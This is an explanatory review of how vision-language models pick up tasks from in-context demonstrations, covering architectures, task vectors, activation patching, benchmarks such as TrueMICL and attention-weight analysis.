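# Locating the task set by demonstrations inside vision-language models

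## How a vision-language model reads demonstrations, and what locating the task would mean

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Most current ones consist of an image encoder joined to a large language model. Many can pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Each worked example, such as a picture followed by its answer, is a demonstration. The new item that the model has to answer, at the end of the prompt, is the query. A "4-shot" prompt has four demonstrations and a "zero-shot" prompt has none. An early large-scale case was DeepMind's Flamingo, whose largest version has 80 billion parameters. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues reported in *Flamingo* (2022) that, with only 32 demonstrations, the model beat the best fine-tuned systems on 6 of 16 benchmarks.

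A score like that shows that the model inferred the task, but not whether the task is represented in a specific part of the model, such as certain layers or attention heads, or whether the model relies on that representation. At the start of 2025, researchers had hardly studied this in vision-language models. A small number of direct studies have appeared since, nearly all on open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the strongest closed models.

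A prompt might contain a picture of a lemon followed by the word "yellow", a picture of a cherry followed by "red", and a picture of a leek followed by nothing. The right continuation is "green". If the two words are instead "sour" and "sweet", the right continuation is a word for how a leek tastes, perhaps "oniony". The query, the picture of the leek, is the same in both prompts, so the difference between the answers can only come from the demonstrations. Task information here means whatever inside the model depends on which task the demonstrations imply, as opposed to what the query shows.

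Real models do much worse on prompts like the lemon one than that tidy example suggests. *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2024) describes two such tests, one on colour and one on flavour, using pictures of fruit and vegetables from Wikipedia. Idefics2, an open model with 8 billion parameters, got 1% right on each test when it received the picture alone. Five picture demonstrations raised that to 41% on colour and 35% on flavour. Repeating the most common answer among the demonstrations would score 24% on colour and 31% on flavour, so the model clearly picked up the colour task but barely picked up the flavour task.

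### From pictures to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it turns each one into a list of numbers before doing anything else. Pictures have to take the same form. In LLaVA, the model that *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, an image encoder computes a feature vector for each patch of the picture. A single trainable matrix then maps each vector into the space of the language model's word embeddings:

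$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

Here $Z_v$ holds the encoder's features and $H_v$ holds the resulting image tokens, which have the same dimension as word tokens. LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network, which *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) found to work better.

A single image can take up hundreds of tokens. LLaVA-1.5 divides it into a 24 × 24 grid and passes on all 576 patches, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), while InternVL3.5 merges each 2 × 2 block and ends up with 256. For Idefics2, Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues trained a pooling module that reduces 729 features to 64, partly because long image sequences make prompts with several images hard to handle (*What matters when building vision-language models?*, 2024). The three images in the lemon prompt therefore take up 192 tokens in Idefics2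 and would take up 1,728 in LLaVA-1.5. The image and text tokens form one sequence, in the order of the prompt. Only the tokens of the two label words differ between the colour version and the flavour version.

The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in the case of Idefics2. After each layer every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents it at that depth. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, write the update for a text-only model as

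$$h_i^{\,l} = h_i^{\,l-1} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_{i,k}^{\,l} + m_i^{\,l}$$

where $h_i^{\,l}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_{i,k}^{\,l}$ is the output of the layer's $k$-th attention head, and $m_i^{\,l}$ is the output of a small network that works on each position separately. The same arithmetic applies once image tokens have joined the sequence. An attention head forms a weighted sum of the hidden states, one layer down, of the current token and the tokens before it. Heads are thus the only parts of the layer that move information between positions, and they move it forward only.

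Because the word that distinguishes the colour prompt from the flavour prompt comes after the lemon picture, the picture's hidden states are identical in both prompts at every layer. No probe or intervention could find the task there. The states at "yellow" can contain the task, and so can those of the cherry and the leek.

The model predicts its answer at the last token of the prompt, often a colon or some other delimiter. It multiplies the final hidden state at this answer position by a matrix with one row per vocabulary item, which gives a score for each possible next token. For "green" to score highest, attention heads must have brought information to this position about what the last picture shows and what task the demonstrations set.

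Layer depth also limits how information moves between positions. An attention head in layer 20 takes the output of layer 19 as input, so information that first forms at an image token in layer 28 can affect later positions only from layer 29 onward. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin et al., 2025) found that this kind of delay hurts performance on image inputs. The states of image tokens came to resemble those of equivalent text only in the later layers, too late to have much effect on the positions after them. Copying the late states back into earlier layers closed about a third of the performance gap between image and text inputs, on average.

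Some newer models don't use this kind of attention in every layer. *ReLoop-UME* (2026) reports that only six of Qwen3.5-2B's 24 language-model layers use full attention. The other 18 use linear attention, which compresses earlier tokens into a running summary of fixed size. Those layers have no ordinary table of weights showing how strongly the answer position drew on "yellow".

### Where the image enters

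In adapter models such as LLaVA, Idefics2 and the Qwen-VL series, a trained connector turns image features into tokens, which the language model processes alongside the words. The connectors differ mainly in how much they compress the image features. LLaVA keeps one token per patch, Qwen2.5-VL merges four neighbouring patches into one token, and Idefics2 pools the whole image into a fixed number of tokens (*Lost in Embeddings*, 2025).

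Some models in this family also add image features after the input layer. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes DeepStack, which takes features from three depths of the image encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers nine models with three separate implementations of the idea. If we trace the lemon prompt through such a model, a change in an image token from one early layer to the next may come from newly added encoder features rather than from the language model's own computation.

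Cross-attention models keep the image out of the text sequence. Flamingo freezes a trained language model and inserts new layers between the existing ones, where text tokens draw directly on image features. Each new layer's output passes through a gate that starts at zero, so the language model's behavior is unchanged at the start of training. A mask limits each text token to the most recent image before it. At the end of the lemon prompt, the answer position therefore has direct access only to the leek. The lemon and the cherry can influence it only through earlier text tokens such as "yellow" and "red", which had direct access to those pictures and which the answer position reaches through ordinary attention. Alayrac and colleagues found that this restriction worked better than giving every token access to all previous images. It also let a model trained on at most five images per sequence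 benefit from 32 demonstrations.

Most research on this design uses OpenFlamingo, an open reproduction with 3 to 9 billion parameters that inserts its cross-attention at every layer, every second layer or every fourth, depending on the version. The model uses two special markers, one where an image belongs and one where its text ends. These separate the demonstrations but carry no information about what the demonstrations contain. *OpenFlamingo* (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in a small test model, leaving the markers' embeddings random and untrained cut 4-shot accuracy on a visual question-answering benchmark from 23.2% to 8.4%, which suggests that the markers matter a great deal.

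A third design has no image encoder. Adept's *Fuyu-8B Model Card* describes a plain language-model architecture that receives raw image patches after one linear projection, row by row, with a special symbol at the end of each row. The model learned to handle text and images together, so the layers that infer the task from the labels also have to do all the visual processing.

The adapter design is now the usual one, and a comparison by Laurençon and colleagues gives one reason. With the image encoder and language model frozen, cross-attention averaged 66.7 on four benchmarks with four demonstrations each, against 60.3 for the adapter. With light fine-tuning of both parts, the adapter led by 69.5 to 67.3. The design also affects where researchers can look for the task. An adapter model has a hidden state for every piece of the lemon in every layer of the language model, and researchers can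 read, copy or delete it. A cross-attention model has no such states, so researchers have to look in the text around the picture.

### Three things that go by the name of task information

Suppose the labels in the lemon prompt change places, so that the lemon is "red" and the cherry "yellow". A model might well still answer "green" for the leek. Fruit together with colour words points to the naming of colours, whichever word stands next to which fruit, and the model could name colours long before it received the prompt. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call this task recognition. In their formal version, the model's prediction depends on the set of inputs and the set of labels but not on how they pair up:

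$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

Task learning, in the same paper, means acquiring a mapping that training never supplied. Give yellow things the label "7" and red things the label "4", show a lemon, a banana, a cherry and a strawberry, and ask about a tomato. Now the pairing is all there is to go on. (The leek is no use as a query here, since the code has no number for green.)

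Pan and colleagues separated task recognition from task learning on 16 text classification datasets with three families of language models. They tested recognition alone by giving the demonstrations random labels. Accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew and demonstrations were added, but with eight examples even models with 350 million parameters beat chance by about 5 to 10 points. They tested learning by using arbitrary symbols as labels. Accuracy then rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations, and with 16 demonstrations two of the largest models matched their own results with natural labels. The boundary between recognition and learning is less sharp than the definitions suggest, because a model that has learned that "7" stands for yellow may just be translating the symbol back into a task it already had. Pan and colleagues concede that this could count as an advanced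 form of recognition.

Three of the six main tasks that Luo and colleagues used are naming colours, flavours and the capitals of countries. A model can do all three before it sees any demonstrations, so locating the task means locating where the model recognises it. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) builds its method on the same point, that if demonstrations change a model's answer to a picture while its weights stay fixed, the model already had the ability to give the new answer. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) uses a text prompt similar to the lemon prompt. It gives a language model "Apple" with the label "Red", then "Banana", and checks whether the label brings up the word "color" inside the model. On film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative", the word "sentiment" showed up only faintly, so a model can evidently do a task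 without any clear trace of the task's name.

The two demonstrations also convey the form of the answer, which is one lower-case English word and perhaps only "yellow" or "red". A model that had picked up only this set of labels would call the leek yellow or red. An induction head, a kind of attention head that finds an earlier match for the current item and copies what followed it, would also produce one of these two labels.

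Yang, Cho and Inoue use "task recognition" differently from Pan. They mean identifying the candidate labels, and they leave the choice of the correct one to task learning. In their scheme, a head that promotes both "yellow" and "red" counts as a recognition head, whereas recognition in Pan's sense already includes getting from the leek to "green". They do expect related words to lie in a common subspace, so such a head might promote "green" as well. In an ordinary classification dataset, the correct label nearly always appears among the demonstrations, so it is hard to tell whether a model has identified the task or only the list of options. The leek is a better query because its colour is not one of the demonstrated labels.

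### "Task vector", a term without an agreed definition

The idea that a task might sit in one place came from text-only models. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took a single hidden state from a prompt with demonstrations, put it into a prompt without any, and the model did the task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) names two concurrent proposals, in-context vectors and function vectors, the second of which sum the outputs of a few selected attention heads. If a language model packs a task into something so compact, a vision-language model built on top of it might do the same when the demonstrations are pictures, and this is the possibility that Luo and colleagues set out to test. What exactly had been found in the text models was less clear. An older usage already applied "task vector" to a direction in a model's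 weights, as Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, point out. Their own definition goes by success: a vector taken from the demonstrations qualifies if inserting it lifts zero-shot performance close to the level that the demonstrations themselves achieve. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, object that the competing notions lack a rigorous basis and sometimes lead to contradictory results. They propose

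$$\theta_k = \lim_{t \to \infty} \left( \mathbb{E}[h_t \mid z = k] - \mathbb{E}[h_t] \right)$$

that is, the average hidden state under task $k$ minus the average over all tasks, as the prompt grows long. For the lemon example this would be the average state over many long colour prompts, minus the average over colour and flavour prompts together. The limit need not exist, and in one of their synthetic tasks, which hides a string of brackets in random tokens, the approach breaks down. The proposal has not settled the matter. A few months later *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) replaced the vector with a set of scalings and additions at every attention head, so that its effect varies with the query.

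### Four claims about a site

To say that a model holds the task at some site, such as one head or the hidden state of one token after one layer, can mean several things. In rising order of strength:

1. The task can be read from the site.
2. Putting the site's content elsewhere produces the task.
3. Removing the site's content destroys the task.
4. The model normally uses the site's content to do the task.

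Reading is the easiest to establish. The standard tool is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states. A probe applied to the hidden state at the label after the lemon, just above the first layer, will separate colour prompts from flavour prompts almost perfectly, because it only has to distinguish "yellow" from "sour". But if researchers move that state to the end of a prompt containing only the leek, there is no reason to expect "green". If the state produces any answer, it will probably be "yellow". *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) accordingly classes probes as passive tools, separate from interventions, in which researchers change a state and record the effect on the output.

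A task can be easy to read from a model's hidden states when the input states it in words. *TaskVICL* (2026) compares a vision-language model's hidden states at the last input position when the same photograph comes with a question about its main object or about its setting. The states differ enough that using them to retrieve demonstrations gives largely different results for the two questions. Control experiments trace most of the benefit of this retrieval to the wording of the task in the input, so the states reflect an explicitly stated task, which is much easier to find than one the model had to infer from demonstrations.

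Suppose a transplant does work, and researchers get "green" when they put the state at the answer position after layer 16 into the leek-only prompt. This procedure, replacing an activation in one run with the activation from another, is called activation patching. Its success would not show that the model depends on that state when it answers the original prompt. If the task information were removed from the state, the heads from layer 17 upward could gather it again from "yellow" and "red", which are still in the prompt. Results from small transformers that Yang, Lin and colleagues trained on regression problems give some reason to take this possibility seriously. In deeper models, the task information appeared to spread across layers, and no single layer yielded as distinct a vector as in shallower ones.

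Removal has a different weakness, which is that it can ruin an answer without showing why. A knockout switches a component off, usually by setting its output or its attention to zero. Suppose that knocking out one head in layer 20 ruins the answer "green". That head may have carried the task. It could just as well have carried information about the pictured leek to the answer position, in which case the flavour prompt and the plain question "What vegetable is this?" will fail too. Or the later layers may produce nonsense because they never received a zero at that point during training. A more informative test replaces the head's output with its output from the flavour prompt and checks whether the answer changes from "green" to "oniony". If it does, the model has kept the information about the leek and only the task has changed. Yang, Cho and Inoue similarly object that knockouts measure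 how much a head matters but not how it contributes.

It is hardest to show that a model uses a hidden state in its normal operation, and successfully patching that state into another run can wrongly suggest that it does. Luo and colleagues gave Idefics2 written demonstrations and a picture as the query, much like writing "lemon: yellow" and "cherry: red" and then showing a picture of a leek. On the colour task the model scored 21%, slightly below the 24% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. A typical failure was to describe the picture instead of doing the task. When they took a hidden state from the same written demonstrations and patched it in at the query, accuracy rose to 53%. Across all six tasks, accuracy was 18% without patching and 51% with it. The demonstrations had produced a state good enough to do the task, but the model mostly failed to apply it without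 patching.

The four claims are ordered by how much evidence they need, but the fourth does not strictly imply the second and third. If ten heads each carried part of the colour task, with some overlap, the model would be using all ten. Yet no single head could make the model answer "green" to a leek-only prompt, and removing any one of them would not stop the model from doing the task.

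## Why the question has been studied less in multimodal models than in text models

Searching for the task inside a model only makes sense if the demonstrations gave the model a task, and researchers had reason to doubt that demonstrations with pictures did. In several early tests, vision-language models did roughly as well after researchers removed the pictures from the demonstrations. This suggested that whatever the models learned from the demonstrations came from the words, so the search would repeat work already done on text models.

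### Tests in which the pictures hardly mattered

In *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* (2024), Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues worked mainly with IDEFICS, an open model with 9 billion parameters. They gave it 16 demonstrations, then either removed the demonstration images or replaced them with random ones from the same dataset. On visual question answering, where every image comes with a question, this lowered scores by only 1.2 to 1.5 points. Scores fell more when they changed the text, by 3.5 points on average when they removed the questions from the demonstrations and by 9.5 when they used random questions.

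The images in the demonstrations did matter when the query was an image with no question. In classification, demonstrations without images raised accuracy by less than half a point over zero-shot. In captioning, the captions alone raised the zero-shot score by 31 points, and including the images raised it by another 20. The contrast with queries that include a question makes sense, because a question like "What colour is the bus?" already states the task, so demonstrations can add little beyond the style of the answer.

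Choosing demonstrations that resembled the query improved most scores because the model could reuse their answers. Baldassini and colleagues found that it then did no better than a majority vote over those answers and tended to copy the last one.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking or Reasoning*, took the demonstrations from a different dataset than the query. For example, a question that needs general knowledge might follow demonstrations about reading text in images. A model that had learned how to answer questions about pictures should benefit from demonstrations from either dataset. OpenFlamingo's accuracy rose steadily with more demonstrations from the query's own dataset, but rose only slightly or fell with demonstrations from the other one. Part of the difference was due to format, since the scoring required an exact match and a correct answer in two words instead of one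 counted as wrong.

They then tested newer models, including open ones with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. For the models that reason before answering, they added step-by-step reasoning to the demonstrations. On three reasoning datasets, demonstrations beat the zero-shot score in only 15 of 42 comparisons, even though each comparison used the best of four shot counts. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 70.2% on one of these datasets without demonstrations and at most 70.0% with them. Supplying correct reasoning as source material for the demonstrations changed accuracy by less than two points in every case. Demonstrations helped more often on OK-VQA, the general-knowledge dataset, where 10 of 12 models did better with them. One of these models, Llama-3.2-11B, rose from 20% to 44%, probably in large part because it learned the expected answer format.

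In all of these datasets, the question states the task. Huang and colleagues distinguish these tasks from ones that are ill-defined without demonstrations, such as working out which operation an unknown symbol stands for, but their experiments cover only the first kind. The results therefore show that demonstrations rarely help a model when the question already states the task, but not whether the model can infer a task from pictures when it has to.

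### Tasks that the question does not give away

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context*, built a benchmark called TrueMICL to test whether models can learn a new mapping from demonstrations, which Pan and colleagues distinguished from recognising a familiar task. It has seven small tasks and 860 examples. In one task, each picture shows a clock, and the answer is the product of the two numbers the hands point to. The model has to work out the multiplication from the demonstrations.

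The average accuracy over the seven tasks, in percent, was as follows:

| Model | No demonstrations | Four, text only | Four, with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 36 | 41 | 78 |
| Idefics3 | 26 | 29 | 42 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 23 | 28 | 45 |

On VQAv2, a standard question-answering dataset, Qwen2-VL scored 78.6%, 78.7% and 79.1% under the same three conditions. So a model that seems to ignore demonstration images on VQAv2 gained 37 points from them on tasks that required them. Results varied widely across those tasks. Qwen2-VL improved only from 24% to 31% on the clocks, and it solved 88% of the Sudoku puzzles without demonstrations, although Chen and colleagues meant every task to be unsolvable without them.

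Even TrueMICL's instructions contain hints. One of them reads "What is the mathematical result of the blue number and the red number?", which leaves only the operation to infer. In *Watch and Learn*, Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on two of the tasks with and without such hints. The model was right nearly 100% of the time when the demonstrations were in text form, and did equally well when it first transcribed the images into text itself. With real images, it scored 78.3% with the original instruction and 44.8% with a generic instruction to look at the demonstrations and answer the query. The model could evidently read the images and could infer the rule from text, but had trouble doing both at once.

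The vaguer instruction may explain some of that last drop, so the shuffling tests in the same study are more informative. On five TrueMICL tasks with the generic instruction, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 66.6% with four correct demonstrations and 32.4% with none. When the researchers shuffled the answers among the demonstrations, accuracy fell to 35.7%, so nearly all of the benefit depended on which picture went with which answer. Demonstrations that followed a different rule lowered accuracy to 16.4%, far below the score with none, as expected if the model follows the demonstrations.

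Shabtay and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 23,578 synthetic problems whose text never states the rule. This raised its average on the five tasks from 59.0% to 76.2%, about the same as the 76.1% scored by Claude Opus 5, a much stronger closed model from Anthropic. On the clocks, Claude Opus 5 scored only 36%, while the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model scored 63%. The weakness is therefore not limited to small open models, and some training can reduce it.

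### When demonstrations do harm

*In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) found that demonstrations can also make a model much worse at a task it could already do. The study tested 11 open models with 0.5 to 11 billion parameters on sorting photographs, items of clothing or drawn shapes into four classes. Qwen2-VL-2B classified 94% of the photographs correctly without demonstrations, but only 43% after one correct demonstration and 38% after 64. Its answers were still valid labels, but with one demonstration in the prompt, 83% of them repeated that demonstration's label.

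Each set of demonstrations came in three versions: one with the true labels, one with the same labels shuffled, and one with arbitrary words in place of the class names. A model that already recognises cats can do well on the first two while ignoring the demonstrations. With arbitrary words, it can beat chance (25%) only by learning which word goes with which kind of picture. Qwen2-VL-7B went from 32% to 80% on the photographs with 16 arbitrary-word demonstrations, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 24% to 61% with eight. Most of the other models stayed near chance. SmolVLM-2B's accuracy with true labels fell only from 80% to 73%, but it learned nothing from the arbitrary words, so it seems to have made little use of the demonstrations.

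Rostami also tested four closed models. Two Amazon Nova models and Claude Haiku 4.5 held steady on the photographs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 88% to 12% after four demonstrations and then partly recovered. All four learned the arbitrary labels, scoring 50% to 89% after eight demonstrations. The Sonnet curve comes from a single run with at most 40 queries, and the open models answered only 25 queries per setting in each run. Differences of ten points could therefore be noise, though a fall from 94% to 43% is too large to be.

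### Where the results conflict

The most favourable results come from *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, which uses pictures that violate an expectation, such as a peacock with three legs or a diamond-shaped stop sign. Without demonstrations, models often give the usual answer instead of the visible one. With 16 demonstrations, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-235B rose by 27.2 points on the altered pictures and by 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter version rose by 15.1 points on the altered pictures and fell by 1.6 points on ordinary ones. If the demonstrations had taught only the answer format, accuracy should have risen about equally on both kinds of picture. Models of roughly 30 billion parameters from five families all improved overall, by 9.7 to 30.3 points.

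The pictures may not fully explain this. The main prompts name the object, so the answer "5" after a question about a dog's legs already suggests that normal leg counts don't apply. The demonstrations also did not reliably help when the model lacked the underlying skill. When the model counted shapes in plain drawings of 8 to 16 shapes, accuracy rose for some numbers and fell for others.

Much of the conflict between these studies comes from differences in how clearly the question states the task. A question about the number of visible legs states it outright, so demonstrations can only change how the model carries it out. With arbitrary labels or a generic instruction, the model has to infer the task from the demonstrations. This may explain why shuffled labels made little difference to the smaller Qwen3-VL models in the study of altered pictures, while shuffled answers lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's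 score by 31 points in the tests by Shabtay and colleagues.

The effect of model size is less clear. Rostami found that parameter count did not predict which models collapsed, and attributed the difference to how developers trained their models to respond to demonstrations. Rostami compared finished models without varying that training, so the explanation is untested. In the altered-picture study, by contrast, gains grew strongly with size within the Qwen3-VL family. The two findings are compatible if size matters within a family but differences between families obscure its effect. Rostami's results fit this reading, since Qwen2-VL-7B learned the arbitrary labels and Qwen2-VL-2B did not.

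Locating the task depends heavily on the choice of model and prompt. Qwen2-VL-7B with arbitrary labels is a reasonable subject because the model demonstrably infers the task from pairs of pictures and words. SmolVLM-2B is unsuitable with the same prompt because it probably has no representation of the task to find. Prompts from VQAv2 are also unsuitable because the question already states the task.

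### Obstacles to looking inside

Pictures also make the standard tools harder to use. In a text prompt, the word "lemon" takes up one or two tokens, and a researcher can copy the hidden state there from one run into another. A picture of a lemon has no single position to copy from. Even in Idefics2, which compresses images heavily, the five pictures of a 4-shot prompt have 10,240 hidden states across all layers. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) got around this in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* by patching all the image tokens together, which can show that the picture's tokens hold some information but not which tokens hold it. Long prompts also take a lot of computation. In Rostami's experiments, prompts with 64 demonstrations exceeded 100,000 tokens, too many for SmolVLM to run.

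Activation patching also needs a second prompt that differs from the first in only one respect. In text, replacing "lemon" with "cherry" leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. A photograph of a cherry differs from a photograph of a lemon in shape, background and lighting as well as colour, and the image patches of the two photographs don't correspond. Using random noise instead is easy, but it produces images unlike anything the model normally receives.

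Researchers have found partial solutions. Salazar and colleagues could change a single property of their drawn shapes. They changed positions in photographs by mirroring the images, which works only for questions about left and right. For object recognition, they paired photographs of different objects under the same question and accepted that the rest of the scene changed too. The team behind the three-legged peacock altered only the property in question and kept a picture only if two annotators who didn't know the intended label both chose that label. Each picture made this way takes a lot of work, and a 4-shot prompt needs five pictures.

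It is also hard to compare text and pictures fairly. Testing whether a model holds a task in the same place when it learns from pictures as when it learns from words requires the same task in both forms. This is feasible for clocks or coloured shapes, which are easy to describe completely. Luo and colleagues built matched tasks of this kind, and so did Wang and Li (2026) in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, where the task is to spot the odd one out. Any description of an ordinary photograph leaves something out. For captioning, a fair comparison is impossible because a text version of the picture would already contain the answer.

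Some of the most familiar models are also unsuitable. LLaVA-1.5 is often used in interpretability work, but it handles several images poorly. Rostami could give the 7-billion-parameter version at most four demonstrations before its output became incoherent, and with arbitrary labels it scored 21%, no better than chance. The 13-billion-parameter version averaged 18.9% on TrueMICL. When Shabtay and colleagues repeated its instruction training with their synthetic problems added to the original data, the score rose to 39.7%. Adding an equal number of ordinary conversations about several images raised it only to 21.5%. Exposure to several images therefore wasn't enough, and the model seems to have lacked practice in inferring rules from them. Findings about how LLaVA-1.5 answers a question about one picture can't simply be applied to in-context learning, because the original model does hardly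 any in-context learning with pictures.

The strongest models are also hard to study internally, because patching requires access to hidden states, which the companies behind closed models don't provide. GPT-4o gained a great deal from the demonstrations in TrueMICL, but Chen and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to its scale or to undisclosed choices in its design and training. Rostami could record that Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance collapsed on photographs, but could not examine what happened inside the model. Very large models are hard to study even when their weights are open, because they take a lot of compute to study. In the altered-picture study, the demonstrations helped the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL more than the 32-billion-parameter one, but the internal analyses covered only models of up to 32 billion parameters.

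### A route that changes with the picture

Researchers who want tight control over their images tend to use drawings, such as the clocks in TrueMICL or Rostami's shapes. Experiments by Salazar and colleagues show why results from drawings may not hold for photographs. Their prompts contain one picture and one question, without demonstrations, and the experiments test how information about the picture reaches the answer position. It can get there directly, if attention heads at the answer position read from the image tokens, or it can go through the question tokens first.

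The main model was Qwen3-VL-4B, with further tests on InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-1.5. Each trial used two prompts with the same question but different pictures and different correct answers. The researchers took hidden states from one run, put them into the other at the same layer, and measured how far the answer moved:

$$\text{restoration} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{before}}}{p_{\text{source}} - p_{\text{before}}}$$

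All three terms are probabilities of the answer that is correct for the prompt supplying the hidden states. The model gives this answer probability $p_{\text{source}}$ on that prompt, $p_{\text{before}}$ on the other prompt without the patch, and $p_{\text{patched}}$ on the other prompt with the patch. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it made the answer as likely as it is on the supplying prompt.

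In a cruder version of the test, they patched all the text tokens in every layer, so that the image tokens supported one answer and the text tokens another. The model's answer showed which it relied on. When the task was to name an object, the answer matched the image tokens for all the drawings and 97% of the photographs. When the task was to give the position of one object relative to another, it matched the text tokens for 98% of the drawings and 91% of the photographs. For the position of a single object within the frame, it matched the image tokens for all 200 drawings but the text tokens for 90% of 1,770 photographs.

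An object's position stayed in the image tokens until the model answered when the images were drawings, but not when they were photographs, so a study that used only drawings would have been misleading about photographs. Listing the possible answers in the prompt also shifted object recognition towards the route through the text.

The complexity of photographs may not have caused the switch. The drawings used four positions, whereas the photographs tested only left against right. The model was also much less accurate on the photographs, with 56% correct against 100% for the drawings, although the patching tests included only pairs in which it got both answers right. Whatever the cause, the model used different routes to answer the same question, and its route could vary in a similar way when it infers a task from demonstrations.

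When the researchers in this study blocked the direct route, the model switched to the route through the text and performed as well as before. A knockout experiment that leaves accuracy unchanged therefore doesn't prove that the model normally works without the removed component.

### The gap in early 2025 and the work since

Lin and colleagues reported in a February 2025 survey that researchers had used causal interventions widely on language models but only to a limited extent on multimodal ones. Extracting the set of components responsible for a given task was "still an open problem" in multimodal models. For in-context learning in vision-language models that generate text, they discussed only two studies of internal task representations, one of them by Luo and colleagues. Most of the available software for looking inside such models displayed attention, and there was no common benchmark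 for comparing interpretability methods on them. They also listed improving multimodal in-context learning through a better understanding of its mechanisms as an open challenge.

The gap has since narrowed, though Wang and Li still described the internal mechanisms as "largely unexplored" in April 2026, in a paper that itself examines and alters attention during in-context learning. Rostami's August 2026 study also includes an attempt at localisation. It adds an adapter, a small set of trainable weights, to one region of Qwen2-VL-2B at a time and trains only those weights on prompts with arbitrary labels. On drawn shapes with 16 demonstrations, the unmodified model scored 39%. An adapter on the connector between the image encoder and the language model raised this to 91%, and one on the first third of the language model's layers raised it to 96%. An adapter of similar size on the last third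 lowered it to 8%.

Rostami concludes that the fault lies where the model combines pictures with labels, not where it produces the answer. The contrast was weaker in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where an adapter on the last third of the layers reached 59% on photographs, compared with 77% for one on the middle third. An adapter also adds new computation, and if it is placed early, many later layers can carry its effects to the answer position. The experiment therefore shows where training can repair the model, but a model that learns from demonstrations without this training may hold the task elsewhere.

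## What attention weights show about the use of demonstrations

Unlike Rostami's adapters, attention weights require no change to the model. The model already computes them on every prompt, so a researcher only has to record them. They show how heavily each position weighted each earlier one, which makes them a natural place to look for signs that the answer position uses the demonstrations.

### What an attention weight measures

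An attention head computes three vectors, $q$, $k$ and $v$, from the hidden state of every token. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ depends on how well $q_i$ matches $k_j$. The head's output at position $i$ is the sum of the $v$ vectors in proportion to these weights:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j$$

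Here $d$ is the number of entries in $q$ and $k$. ($q$ is usually called the query vector, which is unrelated to the query at the end of a prompt.) The weights from one position add up to 1. If a head at the end of the lemon prompt gives "yellow" a weight of 0.3, 30% of the mixture comes from that word. But the weight doesn't depend on $v$, so it doesn't show what the head copied from "yellow", or whether it copied much.

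A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 attention weights for every pair of positions. Researchers have to combine them, and how they do so affects the result. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) averages the last token's weights over the heads of a layer, then sums the averages separately over image tokens and text tokens. These totals favour pictures, because a picture has many tokens. Suppose the answer position in Idefics2 gives a weight of 0.05 to "yellow" and 0.004 to each of the lemon's 64 image tokens. The picture's total is 0.256, about five times the word's, although each image token gets less than a tenth as much as the word.

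Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, correct for length by dividing the average attention weight per token in one part of the prompt by the average over the whole input, so a value of 0.6 means 60% of the average. By this measure, image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B receive less attention than text tokens throughout, though their share grows in the deeper layers.

Averaging over heads can also hide a specialised head. If one head out of 32 puts all its weight on "yellow" and the others put none on it, the average is only 0.03. Wang and Li plotted every head for one randomly chosen 4-shot prompt. Only a few heads put noticeable weight on the text of the demonstrations, and even fewer put any on the pictures.

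### Captioning with more and more demonstrations

dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025), in *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, tested seven models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on three captioning benchmarks: MS COCO, Flickr30K and NoCaps. The models were two versions of InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, OpenFlamingo, and Idefics2 before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written instructions. For each query picture, the researchers retrieved the most similar pictures from the MS COCO training set and put them in the prompt with their captions. They scored the results with CIDEr-D, which compares a caption with human-written ones.

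Models trained on documents that mix several images with text improved or held steady as the number of demonstrations grew. Models trained on single image-text pairs got worse, and LLaVA-1.5's score fell to zero at eight demonstrations.

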